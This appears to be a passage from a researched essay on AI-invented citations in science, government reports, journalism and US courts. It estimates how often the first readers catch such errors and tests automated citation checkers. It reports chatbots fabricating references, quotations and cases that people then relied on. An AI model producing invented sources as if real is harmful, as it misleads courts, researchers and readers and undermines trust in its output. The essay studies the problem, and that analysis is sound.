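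In Sakai and colleagues' data, the share of papers with an invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, an increase that the averages also obscure. These figures are minimums too, because the team checked only references that mentioned arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, or one of the field's main conferences.

### Biomedical papers

In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) examined 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. Their software compared each reference with the record for its PubMed identifier, a number that the main index of biomedical research gives each article. A language model then screened out formatting differences, and the software searched four databases for the remaining references. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 and put the precision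 at 91%, so roughly one detection in eleven was a false alarm. This check did not measure how many invented references the software missed.

About one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that papers from August 2025 alone in the same archive, PubMed Central, contained 8,140 invented references, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in three years. They measured the share of references that they could not match to any known work, without trying to identify individual fakes, and attributed the increase since late 2022 to language models.

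The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. Invented articles have no identifier, so they could count one only if a person or software had attached a real article's identifier to it. Their total is therefore probably much too low. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if something else made references harder to match after 2022. But unmatched references were more common in fields where the writing showed more signs of AI use, which supports their explanation.

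### Why the audits do not give a catch rate

Topaz and colleagues found fake references in 2,810 of 2,471,758 papers, or 0.11% (one in 880). They found 4,046 fakes among 97.1 million references, or 0.004% (one in 24,000). The share of papers affected is about 27 times higher than the share of references because the average paper had 39 references that the software could check, and a single fake was enough to count the paper.

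Neither percentage is a catch rate. Even if all 4,046 fakes came from chatbots and the audit missed none, they would only be the errors that authors acted on, which is N × e × (1 − c) in the formula. Calculating c also requires the number of invented references that authors received (N × e), which nobody has counted.

| Invented references authors received (hypothetical) | Removed by authors | Catch rate |
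|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 954 | 19% |
| 40,000 | 35,954 | 90% |
| 400,000 | 395,954 | 99% |

All three rows are consistent with the audit. The 13 models that Xu and colleagues tested invented between 14% and 95% of their citations, which suggests that authors could have met many fake references. But 91% of the affected biomedical papers had only one or two, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. Authors who copied whole reference lists from a chatbot would usually have ended up with more, so most of these authors either removed many fakes or took only a few references from a chatbot. The published papers look the same in both cases.

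A survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues suggests that many references go unchecked. Of the authors surveyed, 41.5% admitted pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of the reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

The calculation above also counts fakes that editors removed as caught by authors. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in the journal *Nature*, report that software from the company Grounded AI flagged about ten times as many potential problems in submissions as in published work. That suggests publishers stop most of them, although the comparison comes from the chief executive of Grounded AI, which sells the software. Zhao and colleagues seem to show the opposite. They followed papers from bioRxiv, a site where biologists post work before peer review, and found that 85.3%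 of the invented references remained in the versions that journals published.

Both findings could be right, because Zhao and colleagues followed only papers that journals eventually published. When a journal rejects a manuscript, it keeps the fake references out of print without correcting them. One editor told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. ICLR, another leading AI conference, had GPTZero screen more than 700,000 citations in submissions for 2026. GPTZero flagged citations in about 1,000 manuscripts. The organisers rejected those in which they found invented references, but would not say how many they rejected. That number would help show how well the screening worked, but not how many fake references authors had deleted before submitting.

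### False references before chatbots

Long before language models, researchers cited works and authors that did not exist. *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* (Agaimy, 2025) mentions one of the best-known of these authors, Dr O. Úplavici. In 1887, a Czech scientist published a paper called "O úplavici" ("On dysentery"). A German summary mistook the title for the author's name, and other researchers cited Dr Úplavici for about fifty years.

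In Xu and colleagues' audit, an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier rate reflects ordinary human error, such error would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. The true baseline is probably lower, because authors could use ChatGPT from late 2022. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, all 30 references that the researchers confirmed as invented were in papers from 2025 and 2026.

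Auditing software can also create false references of its own. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17% of the 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers about AI were "phantoms" that led nowhere. But İlter's own breakdown puts 78.5% of the phantoms down to errors in extracting text from the PDF files. Only 48 citations, or 0.9% of the total, matched nothing at all. İlter nevertheless argued that 17% was probably too low. A later version of the paper has the more cautious title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

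Some authors may have cited an invented reference without using a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues note that Google Scholar and reference-management software can contain invented entries, which an author may copy in good faith. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that are listed only because other papers cite them. Such entries also make checking less effective (lower d), because an author who looks up an invented reference may find it listed.

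In other cases, a chatbot garbles a reference to a real paper. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, found that a dental journal had cited a garbled version of one of his papers. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped find references, "which were all independently reviewed and verified", and that the corrupted one had slipped in during drafting. If so, the authors checked their references but then printed a version they had not checked.

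### A government report and a summer reading list

Reports and newspapers have no comparable index of sources to search, so the evidence about them comes mainly from individual cases. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report on its system for penalising welfare recipients. The department had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to write it. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague, which he recognised as an error because he knew her field.

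The report had by then passed through Deloitte and the department. GPTZero later counted 19 invented references among the report's 141 citations, according to Shmatko and colleagues. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing the use of a language model and repaid part of its fee.

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a supplement that recommended 15 books for the summer. Ten of them did not exist, though the list credited them to real authors. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and admitted that he had not checked it, though looking up the titles in a library catalogue would have taken a few minutes. His client, King Features, which supplies ready-made material to newspapers, sold the supplement to the *Sun-Times*. The newspaper had assumed that King Features edited its own material, and said the *Sun-Times* newsroom had neither produced nor approved the supplement.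 As with the lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*, each organisation relied on a check that its supplier had not made, and readers noticed the errors after publication.

### Whether the rest of the work is sound

The reading list consisted only of books, so the invented titles made most of it worthless. In the Deloitte case, the department said the corrections did not change the report's substance or recommendations. That may be true, but the original report, which was partly about whether the system followed the law, also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

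Research papers also vary in how much harm an invented reference can do. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini distinguish references that serve as data from the rest. A review article draws its conclusions from the studies it cites, so an invented study amounts to invented data, while a fake reference in the introduction to a laboratory experiment may not affect the results. Topaz and colleagues found that the rate of invented references was 57% higher in review articles, where they can do the most damage, than in other papers.

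Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, think journals should retract any paper with an invented reference, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough when one or two incidental references are false. He would retract papers whose conclusions depend on false references, and mentioned one in which 18 of the 30 references appeared to be invented.

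Some evidence suggests that manuscripts with invented references tend to have other problems too. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. The moderators do not systematically check references, so they probably rejected the manuscripts mostly for other faults. This is still weak evidence about any particular paper, because the audits tested whether references existed, not whether the data or reasoning were sound.

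The audits also miss references to real papers that do not support the claim they are cited for, an error lawyers also make with real cases. Hosseini considers such inaccurate citations a bigger problem than wholly invented ones.

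## Errors found later by others, and errors never found

An error that a first reader missed usually became public only after a later reader found it and somebody put it on record. This is how the brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, the false references in the Deloitte report and the bromism case came to light. Two more probabilities describe these steps:

R = N × e × (1 − c) × q × p

As before, N is the number of outputs, e is the share that were wrong, and c is the catch rate. In addition, q is the chance that a later reader finds an error the first reader missed, p is the chance that an error, once found, enters a public record, and R is the number of recorded errors.

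Errors that were found later and recorded are the easiest to count, but their number alone is not enough to calculate what share of errors first readers caught. Suppose a database holds 2,000 recorded errors, and one in ten of the errors that first readers missed was recorded. First readers then missed 20,000 errors. If they had received 40,000 errors, they caught half, and if they had received 400,000, they caught 95%. In practice, the share of missed errors that gets recorded is also unknown, which widens the range further.

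| Chance that a missed error reaches the record (q × p) | Errors missed | Catch rate if readers received 40,000 errors | Catch rate if they received 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40,000 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 90% | 99% |

All six catch rates are consistent with the same 2,000 recorded errors. Court databases complicate this further because they count decisions, not errors. Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*, quoting the *New York Times*, describes a Texas bankruptcy motion with 32 invented citations, which would normally count as a single entry.

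### How a false citation gets counted

UNC Law Library compared three counts from early June 2026. Lexis had put warning notices on 889 decisions that discussed false citations, Westlaw had put them on 797, and Charlotin's database listed 1,058 US cases. All three counts leave out false citations that no court wrote about. The librarian who compared them found it "somewhat chilling" to see only the people who were caught and whose court reported it.

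The counts also depend on how people collect them. The librarian had found new cases through an automatic Westlaw search for the wording of Westlaw's notice, but the search stopped working when Westlaw changed that wording. Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). He said the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much". If he had stopped, his total would have levelled off even if lawyers had kept making these errors.

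State courts are probably the largest gap in the three counts. About 720 of the 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database came from federal courts, as did 645 of Westlaw's 797. Yet The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that the vast majority of all US court cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw. Some of the difference may be real, since many minor state cases involve little written legal argument. But a false citation in a state trial court is almost certainly less likely to appear in any of the three counts.

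### Why the count can rise

Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) reported a sevenfold increase during 2025 in the number of lawyers and self-represented people whom courts caught misusing AI. Any of these changes would be enough to produce it:

- People received seven times as many false citations (N × e).
- The chance that a missed error reached the record (q × p) rose from 10% to 70%.
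- The catch rate (c) fell from 95% to 65%.

Smaller changes together could also raise R sevenfold. This would happen if the number of false citations doubled, q × p doubled, and the catch rate fell from 95% to about 91%.

There is evidence that the first two changed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models, released between late 2023 and late 2025, write the same 92 legal documents. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The share fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited lesser-known cases, which take longer to check. A lawyer who switched to a newer model could therefore have received more false citations without using ChatGPT more often.

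Lawyers also have a growing financial reason to look up their opponents' citations, which raises q. Bloomberg Government describes an Illinois case in which a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that discovered their false citations. It is harder to tell whether first readers became more or less careful, because the other changes could hide a change in either direction.

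### Who found the errors

Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers often found false citations and judges sometimes did, but it gives no numbers. Pfefferkorn's 114 cases include some found by opposing lawyers and some by judges, but she did not count them separately.

Opposing lawyers have the most to gain from finding the other side's errors. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case in which they found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes how the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner told another large firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, about errors in one of its motions. Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed its work only because of this warning, and reported citation errors in earlier submissions as well.

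Judges may find false cases during ordinary work. One court, quoted in *Obligation to Cite Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, found them by "looking up the key cases cited by the lawyers" to see whether it agreed with the lawyers' reading. This method works best for citations that matter to the outcome. If a citation supports an undisputed point, neither the judge nor the opponent has much reason to open the case, so an error there is probably less likely to be found.

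Later readers in other fields see different things.

| Field | Later readers | What helps them find errors | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Opposing lawyers, clerks, judges | An opponent gains from finding a mistake, and citations can be looked up | Errors on undisputed points |
| Software | Code reviewers, automated scanners | They have the code itself, and a scanner can search all of it for known patterns | Flaws that depend on what the program is supposed to allow |
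| Medicine | Pharmacists, doctors | They can question an unsafe dose or an odd set of symptoms | The chat, and anything the patient did without them |
| Publishing | Editors, peer reviewers, the public | References can be looked up | Misused sources, if they check only that a source exists |

A scanner could easily detect the unsafe database query in the earlier example. The flaw that let anyone edit anyone else's profile would be harder to detect, because the scanner would need information about who should have permission. In medicine, there may be nobody else to notice an error until somebody is ill. The man with bromism, for example, bought the chemical online, so no pharmacist had to approve the purchase.

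Peer reviewers can look up references as easily as an opposing lawyer can look up cases, but they gain little by doing so. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, most reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. So q can be low even when people have the means to find an error.

### Readers who assumed someone else had looked

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fake. The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his writing. Mixon, in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, adds that the lawyer then put the brief through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but the fake quotations still reached the court. The opposing lawyers apparently missed them too, and learned of the problem when the court ordered the lawyer to explain himself.

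The court fined him $10,000 but refused to make him pay his opponents' legal fees, because they had not alerted it to the invented cases. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points out that lawyers could once fairly safely assume that the cases an opponent cited existed. They still had reason to check whether those cases supported the argument. The assumption saved time when invented cases were rare, but it made lawyers less likely to notice them.

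In a dispute over custody of a dog, two lawyers and a trial court failed to catch two fake cases, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited the cases in a letter refusing shared custody. The lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, replied without objecting to them, then drafted a proposed order that cited them as real. The trial court adopted the order. Torres Campos appealed, arguing that the court had relied on fake cases. The appeal court agreed that this was an error, but held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had put the cases in the order.

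A second reader adds an independent check only if they would look regardless of what the first reader did. For example, a judge who looks up only the citations that the opposing lawyer has disputed won't find any errors the lawyer missed.

Two readers can miss the same errors even when neither relies on the other. Suppose half of the false citations are easy to spot and each reader finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reader finds 10%. Each reader then finds 50% overall. Together they find 99% of the easy ones but only 19% of the hard ones, which is 59% of the total. Two independent checks that each caught 50% would catch 75%. An invented quotation from a real case may be one of the hard ones, because a reader who only confirms that the case exists will miss it.

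Some judges have objected to checking citations for everyone else. In the Minneapolis case *Nuvola v. Wright*, the court wrote that it "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases. It criticised a lawyer for not checking his opponent's citations but did not penalise him. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges, while preparing for the hearing, found that a brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented ten others. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised the errors.

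### False citations in judges' own rulings

Judges read what lawyers file, but in many US state courts they also sign orders that a lawyer has drafted, so a false citation can pass from a brief into a ruling. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial court's order refusing to reopen the judgment relied on cases that did not exist. Judge Watkins (2025), writing for an appeal court, set the order aside. A lawyer had apparently written it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). Its author had never before seen a court report such a citation in a judge's order.

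In another case, a Georgia murder prosecution, the trial court denied Hannah Payne a new trial in September 2025. A prosecutor had prepared the order, and nine of its citations were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that when the chief justice asked the prosecutor at the appeal hearing whether the state had prepared the citations, she said she did not believe so. The Georgia Supreme Court (2026) recorded in its ruling that she later admitted using AI to draft the state's briefs and the proposed order. The court set the order aside and suspended her from practising before it for six months.

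*Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Georgia appeal court dealt with another order that a party's lawyer had drafted, which it called "regrettable". The three cases may mean that Georgia's courts have a particular problem, or that its appeal courts are unusually good at finding and reporting it. In all three, new judges read the order on appeal, a check that trial court orders don't get if nobody appeals.

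In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had used AI to prepare. In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT to research an opinion in a securities case for Judge Neals (2025), against the judge's rules. The court issued the opinion on 30 June, and it stood until the defendants' lawyers wrote to the judge on 22 July. In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order for Judge Wingate (2025). The court issued the order on 20 July and replaced it three days later, after the defendants pointed out errors.

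Both judges said that staff normally put every draft through several reviews, including a citation check, and that these early drafts had gone out by mistake without those reviews. If so, the incidents show that a draft could skip review, but not how many errors the reviews would have caught. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft himself.

The defendants' lawyers knew the cases, so they could recognise many of these errors without looking anything up. The Mississippi order named people who had nothing to do with the case and misquoted state law, while the New Jersey opinion attributed inaccurate quotations to the defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. A false citation on a minor point of law would have been easier to miss.

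Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final version. Someone has to find each case to print it, which makes it harder for the second reader to assume that the first has looked.

### Checking citations automatically

Software could check every citation in a filing, including those no one had reason to doubt. To test this, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University built a set of 1,300 short legal texts in which the errors were known. They took most of the texts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and planted errors in half of those. About a quarter of the citations in the set were false in some way. The researchers gave several language models access to legal databases and the web and asked them to find the errors.

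| System | Errors found | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 17% |

All but the weakest model found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched case names. GPT-5 also found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed cases, errors that a quick search misses. It found only 53% of wrong page numbers, largely because free databases often leave out official page numbers.

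Gaps in free databases also caused false alarms. Failing to find a case is good evidence that it is fake only if the database is nearly complete. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%. In *Mata*, Schwartz made the opposite mistake, blaming the database for not having a case that was fake.

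False alarms would be a bigger problem in real filings, where false citations should be much rarer than in the test. The results imply that Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged roughly 6% of the sound citations. If 1% of citations in real filings were false, then among 10,000 citations the model would find about 63 of the 100 false ones and raise around 640 false alarms. A clerk would have to look up about 11 flagged citations for each real error. That is still far less work than looking up all 10,000, but a clerk who sees ten false alarms in a row may start to dismiss the warnings.

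The tests also found more than ten mistakes that human authors had made in the original briefs. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, give the example of a brief that cited volume 216 of a series of court reports instead of volume 276. The mistakes were minor, but the human authors had overlooked them, and the researchers were not looking for them.

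Nobody appears to have published a similar search of recent court filings in general. The closest equivalent is Butler Snow's review of more than 2,400 citations, which covered one team at one firm. Researchers could apply the method Zhao and colleagues used for scientific papers to random samples of filings from before and after chatbots became common. The estimate would include errors that no opponent or judge had noticed, so it would not depend on q or p. But like the audits of published papers, it would not give c.

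Limited access to court records is one obstacle to scanning them for errors on a large scale. PACER, the official system for US federal court records, charges by the page, and the free collections have gaps. Canada has a single free database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of recent judgments, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII does not allow automated searches, so researchers could not easily use it for this either.

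### The argument from few known harms

The record may understate how often readers caught errors. A lawyer who deletes a false citation before filing leaves no trace, and neither does a patient who ignores a bad answer. Hundreds of millions of people use these systems every week, yet few serious cases are known. If readers had missed most errors, one might expect far more known cases.

The best numbers for this argument come from the courts. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 known US cases involving AI hallucinations with some 40 million cases filed since January 2023, a rate of roughly one in 40,000. If chatbots supplied false citations in just 2% of those 40 million cases, that would be 800,000 cases. Even if only one in 20 of the cases where people missed the false citations became known, people would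 have missed them in about 19,000 cases and caught them in about 98% of the 800,000.

That conclusion depends on the invented 2%. If chatbots supplied false citations in only 0.1% of the cases, or 40,000, and one in 40 of the missed cases reached the record, people would have missed about 38,000 and caught fewer than 5%. Clio warns that its count includes only the errors somebody caught, and that the 40 million cases include some in which nobody used AI. Most of the 40 million were in state trial courts, where a missed error is least likely to reach the record.

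Outside the courts, a small number of known harms is even harder to interpret, because many errors do no damage. A wrong film recommendation costs somebody an evening at most. In an invented example, people receive 10 million wrong answers, and the public learns of 200 serious harms. Two very different catch rates fit those numbers:

| Catch rate | Errors acted on | Share that cause serious harm | People seriously harmed | Share traced to a chatbot | Known harms |
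|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 200 |
| 0% | 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 200 |

The number of cases the public hears about also depends on how often investigators trace harm to a chatbot. In both rows, 9,800 people suffer serious harm that nobody connects to a chatbot, as can happen when the cause is delayed treatment or pasted code. If investigators traced only one harm in 500, the public would hear of 20 cases instead of 200, even though just as many people were hurt.

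Harm can also stay low for reasons unrelated to the first reader. A doctor may correct a patient's mistake in time, or a security scanner may find a flaw before anyone exploits it. Sometimes the error changes nothing, as when people in the puzzle experiments followed a wrong answer they would probably have given anyway.

*Varghese*, the best-known of the invented cases in *Mata*, could have misled other lawyers. When the judge attached a copy to his sanctions order in June 2023, Westlaw and Lexis published its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an image and added warnings. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision that disciplined a lawyer and described the danger of invented cases. Other lawyers may have been careful, but the publishers' changes had also made the fake much harder to mistake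 for a real case.
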